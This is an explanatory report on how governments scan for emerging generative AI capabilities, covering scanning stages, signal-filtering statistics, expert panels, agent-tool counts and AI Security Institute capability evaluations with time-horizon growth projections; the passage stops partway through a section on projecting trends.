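# Horizon scanning for new generative AI capabilities and their convergence with other technologies

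## What horizon scanning is and who does it

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of threats, opportunities and other changes that may matter to policy. Governments do it to have more time to respond. ChatGPT is a fair example of what they want to anticipate. When the American company OpenAI released the chatbot in late 2022, it set off a surge of public interest in generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, code, molecular designs or other content. (Many of these models now also act as agents, carrying out a task over many steps instead of just answering a question.) Governments were soon writing AI strategies and negotiating over AI risks. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises the British Prime Minister and Cabinet, calls the episode a technology surprise in *Scanning the horizon for the next technology surprise* (2025), a guest article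 for the trade body techUK.

GO-Science uses "technology surprise" to mean a disruptive and unexpected development in science or technology. It may be a research breakthrough, a new use for an existing technology, or much faster take-up than anyone expected. Separate technologies may also combine to do something none of them could do alone, which scanners call convergence. ChatGPT looks mostly like a case of fast take-up. OpenAI had been selling developers access to an earlier language model, GPT-3, since 2020, and anyone could read the research paper that described it. In 2022, OpenAI gave the public a free chat window, and large numbers of people quickly began using it. A scanner who read only scientific papers could have known the technology well and still missed this rapid take-up. Experienced scanners can be surprised too. GO-Science had been scanning for emerging technologies for over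 25 years by 2021, according to *Building our vision for government technology scanning* (2021), and it classes ChatGPT as a surprise.

Horizon scanners look for weak signals, which are early, incomplete evidence of a change that may or may not grow. GO-Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025) describes them as background noise at first, then part of a pattern once someone connects them with other information. Many weak signals never become part of a pattern. In AI, scanners pay particular attention to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because new abilities tend to appear there first. They also watch open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because developers no longer control an ability once it reaches an open-weight model.

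Official definitions describe horizon scanning as a systematic search but differ on how far ahead to look. The British definition, from a 2013 review by Sir Jon Day, places the search "beyond the Parliamentary term", which can mean five years. The European Commission's definition, which *Horizon Scanning in Foresight* (Cuhls, 2020) reproduces, allows a short, medium or long horizon and also includes persistent problems and "matters at the margins of current thinking". The looser European wording is more useful for a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

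### One signal, from search to report

Organisations divide the work differently, but most scans involve setting a scope, searching, filtering, prioritising, assessing and reporting. To illustrate these stages, suppose a small university laboratory posts a paper about a wheeled robot arm that a language model controls. When a researcher asks the robot aloud to fetch the blue mug and leave the pills where they are, it succeeds in 12 of 20 attempts in an unfamiliar kitchen.

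The scope of a scan is the first thing that determines whether a government scanner reads that paper. GO-Science's guidance for officials, *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), tells teams to agree on a "scoping question" before anything else, and to look 10 or 20 years ahead or more. In its example, a team has to choose between the future of the car, of transport and of mobility. A team that picks the car will probably miss changes in how people travel without one. Suppose the scanners work for a health ministry and have asked what could change the care of older people at home by 2040. The robot falls within that question, but nobody would have looked for it if they had asked about the funding of care homes.

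The next step is the search, for which the Government Office for Science suggests starting with no more than ten scanners from varied backgrounds. Each writes one short page a week, which gives about 60 pages in six weeks. They draw on journals, newspapers, interviews with experts, social media and other people's scans. Software can cover far more material. Analysts at Britain's defence laboratory used to review up to 800 articles a month, and according to the Government Analysis Function's *Innovative Horizon Scanning Identifies the Science and Technology of the Future*, an automated system there now sifts more than 300,000. One of the ministry's scanners spots the robot in a researcher's post, goes to the original paper, and writes a page on what the robot did, how it relates to home care and why it might matter. The scanner also records the date, the source, a rough timescale and a category,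 in this case "technological". The categories are partly a check, since counting them shows the team whether it is recording too many gadgets and too little social or legal change.

Filtering reduces the number of signals, and the choice of filter affects which ones are kept. In a scan commissioned by Defra, the environment department, scanners captured signals every day and kept the six most novel each fortnight (Defra, *Weak signals and trend analysis*, 2025). The robot might well fail a novelty test, because researchers have been connecting language models to robots for several years. It would do better with a filter that looks for clusters of related signals. If a second scanner has written about unfilled jobs in home care and a third about the falling price of robot arms, the three pages together may point to a development that no single page suggests.

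To prioritise, the team places each surviving item on a grid of likelihood against impact, then picks perhaps four to eight for the report. The ministry's team rates the robot high impact and low likelihood. GO-Science reserves the label "vital for planning" for items that score high on both, but advises teams to cover unlikely, high-impact items too. This matters because the likelihood score is close to a guess at this stage (20 attempts in one kitchen are very weak evidence about thousands of homes). In 2021, a team would probably have given a mass rush to a chatbot the same rating as the robot.

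After ChatGPT was released, the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) set out to learn how much of the excitement about AI in robotics was hype. It consulted more than 40 experts in government, industry and academia. They thought AI could make robots substantially more adaptable and autonomous, but that the models still made errors, often strange ones, and that robots needed their own datasets and models. The benefits would depend on whether industry adopted the robots, according to techUK's article. A health ministry with this assessment would watch for robot training data and orders from care companies rather than count impressive demonstrations.

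The report itself can be short. It would list the robot as a development with potentially high impact that needs more research, alongside trends that are already well established. Defra's scanners also tagged each item by its use, so that a busy official could see whether it was for information only, pointed to a risk or an opportunity, or might help set research priorities.

### Where scanning stops

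At this point the ministry knows about the robot but has decided nothing. *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice* likewise separates scanning from deciding which issues to act on and how, which typically comes later and needs other tools. Scanning comes near the beginning of a wider set of methods called foresight. Kerstin Cuhls, of the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research in Germany, describes a cycle of gathering intelligence, making sense of it, selecting priorities and implementation. Scanning belongs mainly to the first step. Cuhls complains that many decision-makers now think an automated scan is enough, when its findings are too vague to use until someone works out what they mean for a particular organisation.

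A forecast makes a firmer claim than a scan. A forecaster might give a 15 per cent chance that 10,000 British homes will have a robot like this one by 2032, and in 2032 anyone could check. GO-Science's toolkit uses the word "forecast" more narrowly, for models that project past trends forward, and warns that these become less reliable over the longer term as the world changes. The Government Analysis Function's *Horizon scanning and futures thinking* says that scanning does not aim to predict. This is honest, given how thin the evidence is, but it makes a scan difficult to assess, since a list of things that might happen can hardly turn out false.

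Scenarios are coherent accounts of possible futures that planners use to test plans, not as predictions. The ministry could write one in which care robots are cheap and trusted, and another in which a fatal accident leads Parliament to ban them, then check how well its staffing plan would work in each. GO-Science has written five such scenarios for AI as a whole in 2030, ranging from a slowdown in progress to a take-off, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026).

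Technology assessment starts from a technology that has already been identified and examines how well it works and how it might affect society. GO-Science's robotics study was an assessment of this kind, which the office treats as a step beyond scanning. In practice, these methods overlap. *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which does policy research for its mostly wealthy member countries, sets out a method for spotting new critical risks. The method starts with horizon scanning, feeds crowd forecasts into the scan and ends with scenarios.

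### Who scans

In Britain, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) runs a scanning service for emerging technologies that civil servants across government can use. Many departments also have their own scanning teams, and the Cabinet Office has a foresight team that works across departments, according to GO-Science's *Futures, Foresight and Emerging Technologies*. Canada concentrates more of its effort in one organisation, Policy Horizons Canada, which has served the federal government since 2009. Australian and New Zealand agencies have shared a scanning service and database since 2004, according to the OECD's *Foresight and anticipatory governance* (2021).

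Legislatures want warnings that are independent of ministers. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology publishes horizon scans for MPs and peers, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for the US Congress, has its own centre for strategic foresight. Intelligence agencies also scan, but most of what they find stays secret. The last edition of *Global Trends*, a long-range public report from the US Director of National Intelligence, came out in 2021, and the Director closed the group that produced it in 2025.

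Government AI institutes are a newer kind of organisation in this field. Britain's AI Security Institute employs more than 100 technical specialists, who test advanced models directly for new capabilities and risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws on over 100 experts and has an advisory panel nominated by 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union. It is more a review of existing evidence than a scan, but a government without an AI institute may well rely on it for early warning.

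These bodies differ in what they look for. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has searched early research in fields such as quantum technology, space and solar fuels mainly to find investment opportunities, whereas an AI institute spends much of its time looking for dangers. If both read the paper on the care robot, the Centre might report a promising market, while the institute might ask what happens when the robot misunderstands the sentence about the pills.

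The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026) is the widest survey of this activity, drawing on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025. It found that practice varies widely, from small government units to international initiatives, and that scanners increasingly use AI for the analysis. The technologies it highlights include advanced materials, quantum technologies and bioengineering. It also reports that scanners have trouble interpreting early signals, and that the field needs robust standards and more collaboration between countries.

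Defra and GO-Science choose which signals to keep in very different ways, which is consistent with the lack of standards. If one team selects for novelty and another for impact, the same signal can be prominent in one report and missing from the next, and a minister who reads both cannot tell whether the teams disagree or used different criteria. Fraunhofer ISI's *Scan of scans* provided part of the groundwork for the OECD paper by gathering 64 recent technology scans and helping to classify the organisations that produce them. It included only openly available scans, so it leaves out any that governments keep private, presumably including much of the work on security.

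### Why AI strains the usual method

Horizon scanning developed around technologies that take years to leave the laboratory. A scan may run for several weeks, Defra's trend reports came out every six months, and scanners are advised to look decades ahead. But leading AI companies release new frontier models every few months. If the paper on the care robot says that language models cannot yet plan a task of more than ten steps, that claim may be out of date before the report reaches a minister. In AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international report, calls the gap between the pace of the technology and the ability to put safeguards in place "a critical challenge". GO-Science seems to have adjusted already. Under Sir Jon Day's definition, scanners should look beyond a single Parliamentary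 term, but GO-Science's AI scenarios cover only the next four years, which could fit within one term.

Generative AI is also hard to scan for because it is so general. A scoping question narrows a scan by excluding topics, but a general-purpose model is relevant to almost every question a government could ask. The language model in the care robot might also write software, tutor schoolchildren and help a fraudster draft letters, but the health ministry's scan would pick up only its use in care. The developer can't list every use at release because users keep discovering new ones. Users of open-weight models can do this unobserved, and the international report found misuse of such models particularly hard to prevent and trace, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions* (2026).

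The hardest problem may be that so much of the evidence is private. A new drug has a public record of trials and licences for years before most patients can get it, but the developer of a frontier model can train and test it in private. A scanner who relies on journals and news may see nothing until the finished product is on sale. In the written statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in October 2026 that the government "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks of what they build and needs expertise of its own (Narayan, 2026). The AI Security Institute's tests can supply evidence that a literature search would not find, but only about the models the institute can access.

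## Finding early signals and choosing which matter

A scanner without access to a company's models can still read plenty of public evidence, but the more reliable sources are slower. The delays in this table are approximate.

| Material | What it can reveal | How late it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants and funding calls | What scientists and funders expect to become possible | Often years before any product |
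| Preprints (papers posted before peer review) | New methods and results | Days or weeks after the authors finish writing |
| Journal papers | Results that other scientists have checked | Several months to more than a year after the work |
| Patents | What a company thinks is worth protecting | Usually 18 months after the first filing |
| Investment | Where investors expect a market | Weeks or months after a deal, if the parties disclose it |
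| Code repositories | What developers are building and downloading | The same day |
| Job adverts | What a company plans to do and cannot yet staff | Often before the product, but in vague terms |
| News and social media | Launches, accidents and unexpected uses | Hours after the event |

None of this covers research that AI companies keep to themselves. Following a single development also takes more than one kind of material. For the care robot in the health ministry's scan, a preprint would show that the method exists, while a care company's advert for robot technicians would show that the company means to use it. Investment falls between these two kinds of evidence. The OECD presents figures on venture capital for AI firms since 2012 alongside its *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. A sharp rise in such figures means that investors expect to make money, but they sometimes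 expect this before anyone knows whether the technology works.

*Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval* (Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes how analysts at the NIHR Innovation Observatory, a British centre that scans for new health technologies, rely on patents, press releases, news, funding calls and early trial registrations for ideas at the earliest stage. By the time peer-reviewed papers and regulators' documents are available, the people who need to know about a technology usually know already.

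A scanner who waits for good evidence, such as official figures, can start too late. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues, 2025) points out that the earliest reports of COVID-19 came from individual doctors in Wuhan, while the authorities were still failing to acknowledge the problem.

### Counting the tools that agents use

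Code repositories have become more useful to scanners now that AI models act as agents. To send an email or pay a bill, an agent needs a tool, which is software that connects the model to a mail account or a bank. Developers publish many of these tools openly, mostly using a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study for Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), collected 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 and sorted them by what they let an agent do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file, transferring money or steering a drone.

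Software development accounted for 67 per cent of the tools and 90 per cent of the downloads. Action tools' share of use rose from 27 to 65 per cent in 16 months, mainly because developers were downloading general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. The share of newly published MCP servers (the small programs that package tools together) written with detectable AI assistance rose from 6 per cent in January 2025 to 62 per cent in February 2026.

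The most useful number for a regulator may be a small one, such as the count of servers that can make payments. That count grew from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later, according to *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same project by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Many of these servers handle cryptocurrency, where mistaken payments may be irreversible. AISI worked with the Bank of England on the project, and a financial regulator could use a count like this to decide when it needs rules for payments by agents.

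Stein argues that such tools give early warning of what the wider public will use. An unofficial tool connecting agents to Google Calendar appeared on GitHub, a site where developers share code, in December 2024. Anthropic added its own version to Claude in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT that August. A lead of four to eight months would be valuable, but this is one case, and it is easy to pick with hindsight. Many other tools published that winter presumably never became mainstream products. To judge how well new tools predict wider use, a scanner would need to know what share of earlier ones did.

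The usage figures are also incomplete. They count downloads, so Stein could not see whether anyone ran a tool after downloading it, and they cover only 42,498 tools, about a quarter of the total. The location data come from a package index with mostly Western users, so China's share of about 5 per cent is probably too low. The total also depends on the counting method. In August 2026, *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the security company Island had examined 475,865 tools, more than two and a half times AISI's total. Island used a different method, so the gap does not measure growth.

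### How software picks out a signal

These sources produce more than anyone can read, so scanners use software to filter the material first. GO-Science's *Automating Horizon Scanning using Artificial intelligence (AI)* describes a team that uses language-processing software to find emerging terms and pass promising phrases to human scanners.

The simplest way to find early signals is to list every phrase used in, say, the past ten years of abstracts, and flag any phrase in newer abstracts that is not on the list. This catches new names, but researchers often rename old ideas. They also describe new ideas in existing terms such as "language model", which was a familiar phrase decades before ChatGPT.

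Burst detection software finds sudden rises in a phrase's use by comparing how often it appears now with how often it appeared before. If 4 in every 100,000 abstracts mentioned "robot foundation model" last year and 60 do this year, the software flags the phrase. It would ignore a rise from 4,000 to 4,056 for "robot" as ordinary variation, even though that increase is also 56 per 100,000.

*Weak signals in Science and Technologies* (Eulaerts, Grabowska and Bergamini, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports 221 weak signals in papers and patents, found by combining text mining with measures of this kind. Its "activeness" score is the share of a topic's documents since 1996 that appeared from 2021 to 2023. A second score, "persistence", is the span of years over which documents on the topic have appeared, so a low number suggests a young field. An old topic can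 still score high for activeness. Reconfigurable intelligent surfaces, which are panels that steer radio waves, scored 95 per cent even though research on them goes back more than two decades, so a search for new terms alone would have missed their revival.

The same list shows that counting publications can be a slow way to spot new topics. The report came out more than two years after the release of ChatGPT, yet it lists large language models as a weak signal. It also lists mRNA vaccines, which hundreds of millions of people had received by the end of 2021. Part of the delay came from the data, which ended in mid-2023, but the method is also slow because a topic can only score highly once many people have published on it. An official who works in another field may still learn something from the list, but a specialist probably won't.

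Once the software has some promising phrases, it groups the documents they came from. One way is to group papers that cite the same earlier work, on the assumption that they deal with similar problems. This works as soon as a paper is published because it uses the paper's own references, not citations from later papers, which may take years to appear. It doesn't work for news, job adverts or most code, which rarely cite anything.

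For those, software can group documents by meaning. A language model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists, a and b, is the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

With lists of only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. A paper on "domestic manipulation policies" and a news story about a machine that tidies kitchens can score as similar even if they share hardly any words. (Scanners can use the same distances to look for separate fields that are moving closer together.)

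Schmidt and colleagues built a screening tool called AIDOC on this principle. An analyst marks at least three relevant documents, and AIDOC ranks the rest by their similarity to a sample of up to ten of the marked documents. The analyst reads the top of the list, marks more documents, and requests a new ranking. In a later version, a language model also assesses each document, using a prompt that gives the inclusion criteria in plain English. The model must answer YES if the document is relevant or unclear, and copy out the passage that decided its answer so that a human can check it quickly. A YES adds 1 to the document's similarity score, which puts it above every document that got a NO.

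Language models can also filter and summarise the material that scanners collect. In 2018, staff at what is now the UK Health Security Agency spent half of each day searching nearly a hundred online sources for rumours of disease. The agency has since used language models on a news database covering more than 100 languages, according to Miles and colleagues. The models remove repeated reports of the same outbreak and summarise which disease or symptom the reports describe, where and when.

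### How much work the software saves

Schmidt and colleagues tested AIDOC on 12 completed health scans, three of them about generative AI. An analyst had already decided which records in each scan were relevant, so the researchers could replay the scans and see how quickly the tool would have brought those records to the top. They used two standard measures, recall and precision. Recall is the share of all relevant records that the search finds. Precision is the share of flagged records that are relevant, which would be very low for a tool that achieved perfect recall by flagging everything.

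Their main result is that an analyst could find 95 per cent of the relevant records with about 65 per cent less reading. That saving is theoretical because it assumes the analyst stops at the right moment, and in a live scan the analyst doesn't know how many relevant records remain unread. When the researchers added a statistical rule for deciding when to stop, the saving fell to about 20 per cent.

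The theoretical saving also varies a great deal between subjects. It averaged 42 per cent across all 16 datasets in the main comparison, or 50 per cent with a language model. Four of those datasets are toxicology reviews, on which AIDOC did very well. The 12 real horizon scans alone averaged about 31 per cent, or 39 per cent with a language model. On the three generative AI scans, the version with a language model saved between 26 and 42 per cent of the reading, which is still substantial but short of the headline figure.

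The worst results came from a scan of news about quantum technologies. Basic AIDOC did no better there than reading the articles in random order. A language model raised the saving to 29 per cent, and it rose to 50 per cent when the researchers stopped counting articles about distant or speculative uses as relevant. So the software performed worst on vague, early material, which horizon scanners most want to find. The test also measured AIDOC against one analyst's decisions, so AIDOC was not penalised for missing signals that the analyst had missed too.

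Foresight practitioners report smaller gains. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), written with the OECD, presents a survey of 167 foresight experts in 55 countries. Two-thirds already used AI in their work, and 60 per cent of those users applied it to horizon scanning. They valued it most for saving time, but the majority, who used it for simple research tasks, estimated the speed-up at only about 10 to 15 per cent. The most common reservation was that the output was unreliable, shallow or unoriginal. In the private sector, 93 per cent of respondents said they had the skills to use AI in foresight, compared with 53 per cent in the public sector, where confidentiality rules often stop officials from giving documents to a chatbot. The respondents came from the organisers' own networks and described their own experience, so the survey is better evidence of what practitioners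 think of AI than of how well it performs.

### Why most flags are false

Even a good filter produces mostly false alarms when real signals are rare. Suppose a government team collects 50,000 documents in a year and 100 of them contain a real signal. The team's software catches 90 per cent of the real signals and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 49,900 documents. It therefore flags 90 documents correctly and 2,495 wrongly, so only about 3.5 per cent of the 2,585 flagged documents contain a real signal.

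In this example, a human reader then checks the flagged items and keeps 90 per cent of the real signals and 5 per cent of the false ones.

| Stage | Real signals | Other documents | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 100 | 49,900 | 0.2% |
| After the software | 90 | 2,495 | 3.5% |
| After the human reader | 81 | about 125 | 39% |

The human reader narrows the 2,585 flagged documents to about 206, few enough for a panel of experts to discuss. At two minutes each, reading the flagged documents takes 86 hours, or a little over two working weeks, while reading all 50,000 would take most of a working year. However, the team has now lost 19 of the 100 signals. Ten of those were never flagged, so even a better reader would have missed them.

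These figures assume that the human and the software make unrelated mistakes. But an exaggerated press release that misleads the software may well mislead a tired reader too, and the final list would then contain more false signals than the table indicates.

Even if the software were tuned to catch all 100 real signals, the share of flags that are real would rise only from 3.5 to 3.9 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 to 1 per cent instead would leave 499 false alarms and raise that share to 15 per cent. But a stricter filter usually misses more real signals, and a government may care more about one missed danger than about a week of wasted reading.

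A tool can also look good in a test and disappoint in use if relevant records are more common in the test. In Schmidt and colleagues' 12 scans, between 0.7 and 23 per cent of the records were relevant, because analysts had already searched for a particular topic. If 20 per cent of the 50,000 documents were real signals, the same filter would return 9,000 true flags and 2,000 false ones, so 82 per cent of its flags would be real. A team scanning the whole of AI for surprises is much closer to the 0.2 per cent case.

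Missed signals are harder to measure than false alarms, because a random sample of the documents the software rejected can easily contain none. In this example, it rejected 47,415 documents containing 10 real signals, so a sample of 500 has only about a one in ten chance of including even one. A team that found none could wrongly conclude that its filter misses nothing. Another check, which takes less reading, is to plant some documents that the team already knows to be important and see whether they get through, though known signals are probably easier to catch than unknown ones.

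### Asking experts to choose

Two hundred documents are still far too many for a minister to read, so a panel of experts usually makes the final choice. How the organisers combine the experts' opinions can matter as much as the opinions themselves.

The best-known method is Delphi, which researchers at the American think tank RAND developed in the 1950s. Each expert scores every item alone. The organiser then sends the whole panel the spread of scores and the reasons given, without names. Everyone scores again, and the process usually stops after two or three rounds. Anonymity lets a junior researcher disagree with a famous professor, and lets the professor change position, without embarrassment. The panel can still be wrong, and its scores may converge either because experts heard a good argument or because they grew tired of being the odd one out.

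Panels commonly score items for impact, likelihood and novelty, but the ranking can depend on how the organiser combines the scores. Suppose one development scores 9 out of 10 for impact and 2 for likelihood, and another scores 5 for both. The first ranks higher if the organiser averages the scores (5.5 to 5), but the second ranks higher if the organiser multiplies them (25 to 18). Novelty complicates the ranking further, because the newest developments tend to have the least evidence behind them and so get low scores for likelihood.

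Voting is quicker. Each member gets a fixed number of votes to give to the items that seem most important. Many scans start with a discussion. ESPAS, the network through which European Union institutions share long-term analysis, reports that scanners from different institutions discuss weak signals in six monthly workshops, and a separate workshop then picks those that matter most for policy. The tenth report from this process contains 15 signals, and ESPAS says policymakers judged three of them potentially the most important. In a yearly biodiversity scan, a panel of scientists, policymakers and practitioners also lists 15 threats and opportunities. The 2026 list includes new AI tools, according to BES-Net.

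All these methods can give a low ranking to an item that only one panel member understands. Suppose the health ministry asks five people to score three developments for importance, from 1 to 10.

| Development | Nurse | Economist | Lawyer | Care manager | Roboticist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that writes up home visits | 7 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 6.4 |
| Chatbots that answer patients' questions | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6.0 |
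| A robot that follows spoken instructions in an unfamiliar kitchen | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 4.2 |

The first two developments are familiar, and everyone gives them a respectable score. The robot comes last because four members see only that it fails 8 times out of 20. The roboticist knows that robots often fail outside the room they were trained in, and is astonished that this one worked at all. Averaging the scores means counting four uninformed guesses as evidence against the robot.

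A second Delphi round could make this worse if the organiser sends back only the average. The roboticist may move towards it by lowering their score from 10 to 7, which reduces the robot's average to 3.6. If the organiser also sends back the roboticist's explanation, and the nurse and the care manager both raise their scores to 7, the robot's average rises to 5.8, just behind the chatbots.

The organiser can also ask people how well they know each subject and weight their scores accordingly. If the roboticist rates their knowledge of the robot at 5 and the other four rate theirs at 1, the robot's weighted average is (3 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 5 × 10) / 9, or about 6.8. If everyone knows the other two developments equally well, the robot moves to the top. But weighting can distort the ranking, because roboticists may be inclined to think robots important. It is safer to discuss any item with a wide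 spread of scores before ranking it, or to reserve a place in the report for one item that a single member feels strongly about.

### The United Nations scan of 2026

One way to scan is to consult many experts briefly, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board did for *Horizon Scanning 2026* (2026). The Board, which advises the Secretary-General, took input from 192 scientists and technologists across different regions and disciplines, drawing on 11 affiliated scientific networks. It asked where science and technology were most likely to affect the UN's work over the next 12 months and the next five years. The survey took ten minutes to complete, according to the Global Young Academy's *SAB 2026 Horizon Survey*, a notice inviting scientists to take part.

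The Board's main message on AI was that it is changing from a set of separate tools into infrastructure. Research bodies, governments, health services and environmental agencies are moving from experiments with AI to routine dependence on it, which makes accountability and transparency more pressing. The experts saw governance gaps as the biggest source of risk, and worried about slow regulation, unequal access, opaque systems, misuse of data and declining trust. They also thought AI and biotechnology could speed up progress on climate and health if access and governance were fair. Among other things, they wanted the UN to lead on global norms.

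This is sensible, but it is hard to find a weak signal in it. By January 2026, most people who followed AI would have agreed with nearly all of it. The method may be the reason. In ten minutes an expert can name a broad concern but can hardly explain an obscure result, and when a board summarises 192 such answers, the concerns that many people share will be the most prominent, much as the familiar developments were in the health ministry's table. The Board has presented its science and technology outlook to the UN's Senior Management Group, and has prepared briefings on narrower subjects, including how to verify frontier AI, according to the UN (2026). Senior officials responsible for everything from peacekeeping to food aid may still find it more useful to know what a wide range of scientists agree on than to see a list of surprising preprints.

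### Hype, missing languages and old text

Software that counts words cannot distinguish progress from excitement. The 221 weak signals that Eulaerts and colleagues found include the metaverse and non-fungible tokens, although interest in both had already faded by the time the report came out. The problem is worse with news. Schmidt and colleagues also built a tool called SCANAR, which collects up to 100 Google News articles for each search query and ranks them mainly by their position in Google's results. This saves much copying and pasting, but a search engine may well favour stories that are already prominent. SCANAR identifies duplicates by matching both title and address, so if ten websites rewrite one press release under different headlines, they still count as ten articles.

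The usual remedy is to look for a different kind of evidence, preferably one that takes money or effort to produce. A hundred articles about care robots might all come from one publicity campaign, but repeat orders from care companies are much harder to fake. Eulaerts and colleagues similarly compare a topic's share of papers with its share of patents, since a rise in patents suggests that companies see something worth selling. Relying on such evidence protects a team against hype but slows the team down, because orders and patents come later than articles.

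Teams can also miss signals because of language. Respondents to the World Economic Forum survey worried that AI tools rely on English-language, Western and historical material. A team that reads only English will tend to hear about a Chinese or Brazilian development only after an English-speaking journalist reports it. Machine translation makes it easier to search in many languages, as the UK Health Security Agency's system shows. But it can't help where the original data are missing, as with the agent tools that Chinese developers download from services AISI did not track. For those, a team needs local contacts or a partner government.

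Panels also have blind spots. The UN scan covered many regions and disciplines, but the people it asked were scientists and technologists. A fraud investigator or a secondary-school teacher may notice a new use of AI before they do. Panels can correct for this by inviting such people and letting them leave blank any item they can't judge.

Some horizon scanners have tried using a chatbot to challenge a panel that agrees too easily. In a Brazilian project that Miles and colleagues describe, experts overwhelmingly expected a virus to cause future outbreaks of infectious disease. When the researchers asked Microsoft's Copilot how a group of experts would answer, it gave bacteria a substantial minority of the votes. The chatbot was only producing plausible answers from past writing, so this isn't evidence that bacteria are the greater threat. The researchers suggest using the difference to start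 a discussion about why the real panel was so sure.

Dependence on past writing is also the main objection to using language models to look for new things. The World Economic Forum's *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us* (2025) warns against handing judgement to "algorithms trained on yesterday's knowledge". One of the models that Schmidt and colleagues used had learned nothing after October 2023, so from memory it could only judge whether an idea was new as of that date. Newer models and web search reduce the problem, and narrower questions also help. A team can give the model a new document and a list of the signals already recorded, then ask whether the document describes anything missing from the list and which sentence describes it. Language models do this kind of reading task fairly well, and a human can check the answer in seconds.

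The World Economic Forum also suggests running several AI tools in parallel and comparing their results. This should catch some invented facts, but it is less likely to catch errors and omissions that the tools share, because the leading models learned from much of the same text.

Practitioners in the survey also feared that they would lose their skill at spotting patterns if they left too much of the work to AI. A junior scanner who only checks what the software flags never learns to recognise a signal it missed. Teams can guard against this by having each scanner read a few sources in full every week, with no filter.

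## Testing AI models and projecting the trend

Reading documents and asking experts only work if someone has noticed a new ability and described it accurately, and the developer of a frontier model may not want to do so. A government can check for itself by running capability evaluations, which are controlled tests of what an AI model can do. Britain founded AISI in 2023 largely for this purpose. By the end of 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

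Some tests are sets of questions that software marks automatically. In others, a model writes a long answer, such as a laboratory procedure, or is given a computer and a goal. AISI also compares people who have a model's help with people who don't. The subjects include chemistry and biology, where models already beat experts with PhDs on some question sets. Hacking ability is especially easy to track because success is easy to check. In a typical task, the model succeeds if it retrieves a hidden piece of text from the target system.

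A single result is of limited use for horizon scanning, so AISI gives each new model the same tasks, usually ten times each, and charts the best score so far. In late 2023, the best models succeeded less than 9 per cent of the time on apprentice-level cyber tasks. Two years later they succeeded about half the time, and during 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete a task that normally requires more than ten years' experience. Repeating the tests in this way can show an ability growing before anyone outside AISI has reported using it.

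AISI tells readers not to treat the series as a forecast. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the results as what AI systems can do in controlled tests, not as a prediction or a measure of real-world risk. But a minister setting a security budget for the next two years will want to project the results anyway, and AISI's published growth rate makes this easy.

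### Measuring a model in human time

A success rate depends on how hard the tasks are, so 50 per cent on one test may mean something quite different from 50 per cent on another. METR, a research non-profit, developed a measure that is easier to compare, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

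AISI applies the method to a suite of small, self-contained hacking tasks. Each task's length is the time AISI thinks a human expert would need to complete it. These lengths come from timing experts on more than a third of the tasks and from expert estimates for the rest. A model then attempts every task. It generally succeeds less often on longer tasks, and AISI estimates the length at which it would succeed 80 per cent of the time.

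The choice of 80 per cent as the success rate strongly affects a model's time horizon. Suppose a model's odds of success halve whenever a task takes twice as long. If the odds are 4 to 1, or 80 per cent, on a 16-minute task, they are 2 to 1 on a 32-minute task and 1 to 1, or 50 per cent, on a 64-minute task. The model's time horizon is therefore 16 minutes at 80 per cent and 64 minutes at 50 per cent. Someone who compares one organisation's 80 per cent figure with another's 50 per cent figure could see a fourfold difference between equally capable models.

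AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the American company Anthropic released in September 2025. AISI estimates that the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in the suite. The 16 minutes refer to the experts' time, and the model might take two minutes or an hour. AISI also warns that human time is an inexact guide to difficulty, since models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and have little trouble with others that people find hard.

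AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Without this limit, this year's model might outscore last year's simply because the testers let it work for longer.

### From 16 minutes to a growth rate

To measure the pace of progress, AISI takes the most capable models at each date and fits an exponential curve to their time horizons. Such a curve assumes that the horizon always takes the same time to double, whether it is growing from 5 minutes to 10 or from 5 hours to 10. If H0 is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months that have passed and d is the doubling time in months, the horizon is:

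H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

Starting from 16 minutes, a doubling time of 8 months gives one and a half doublings in a year, for a result of about 45 minutes (16 × 2^1.5). A doubling time of 4.7 months gives just over two and a half doublings, for a result of about 94 minutes. The gap between the two projections grows quickly after the first year.

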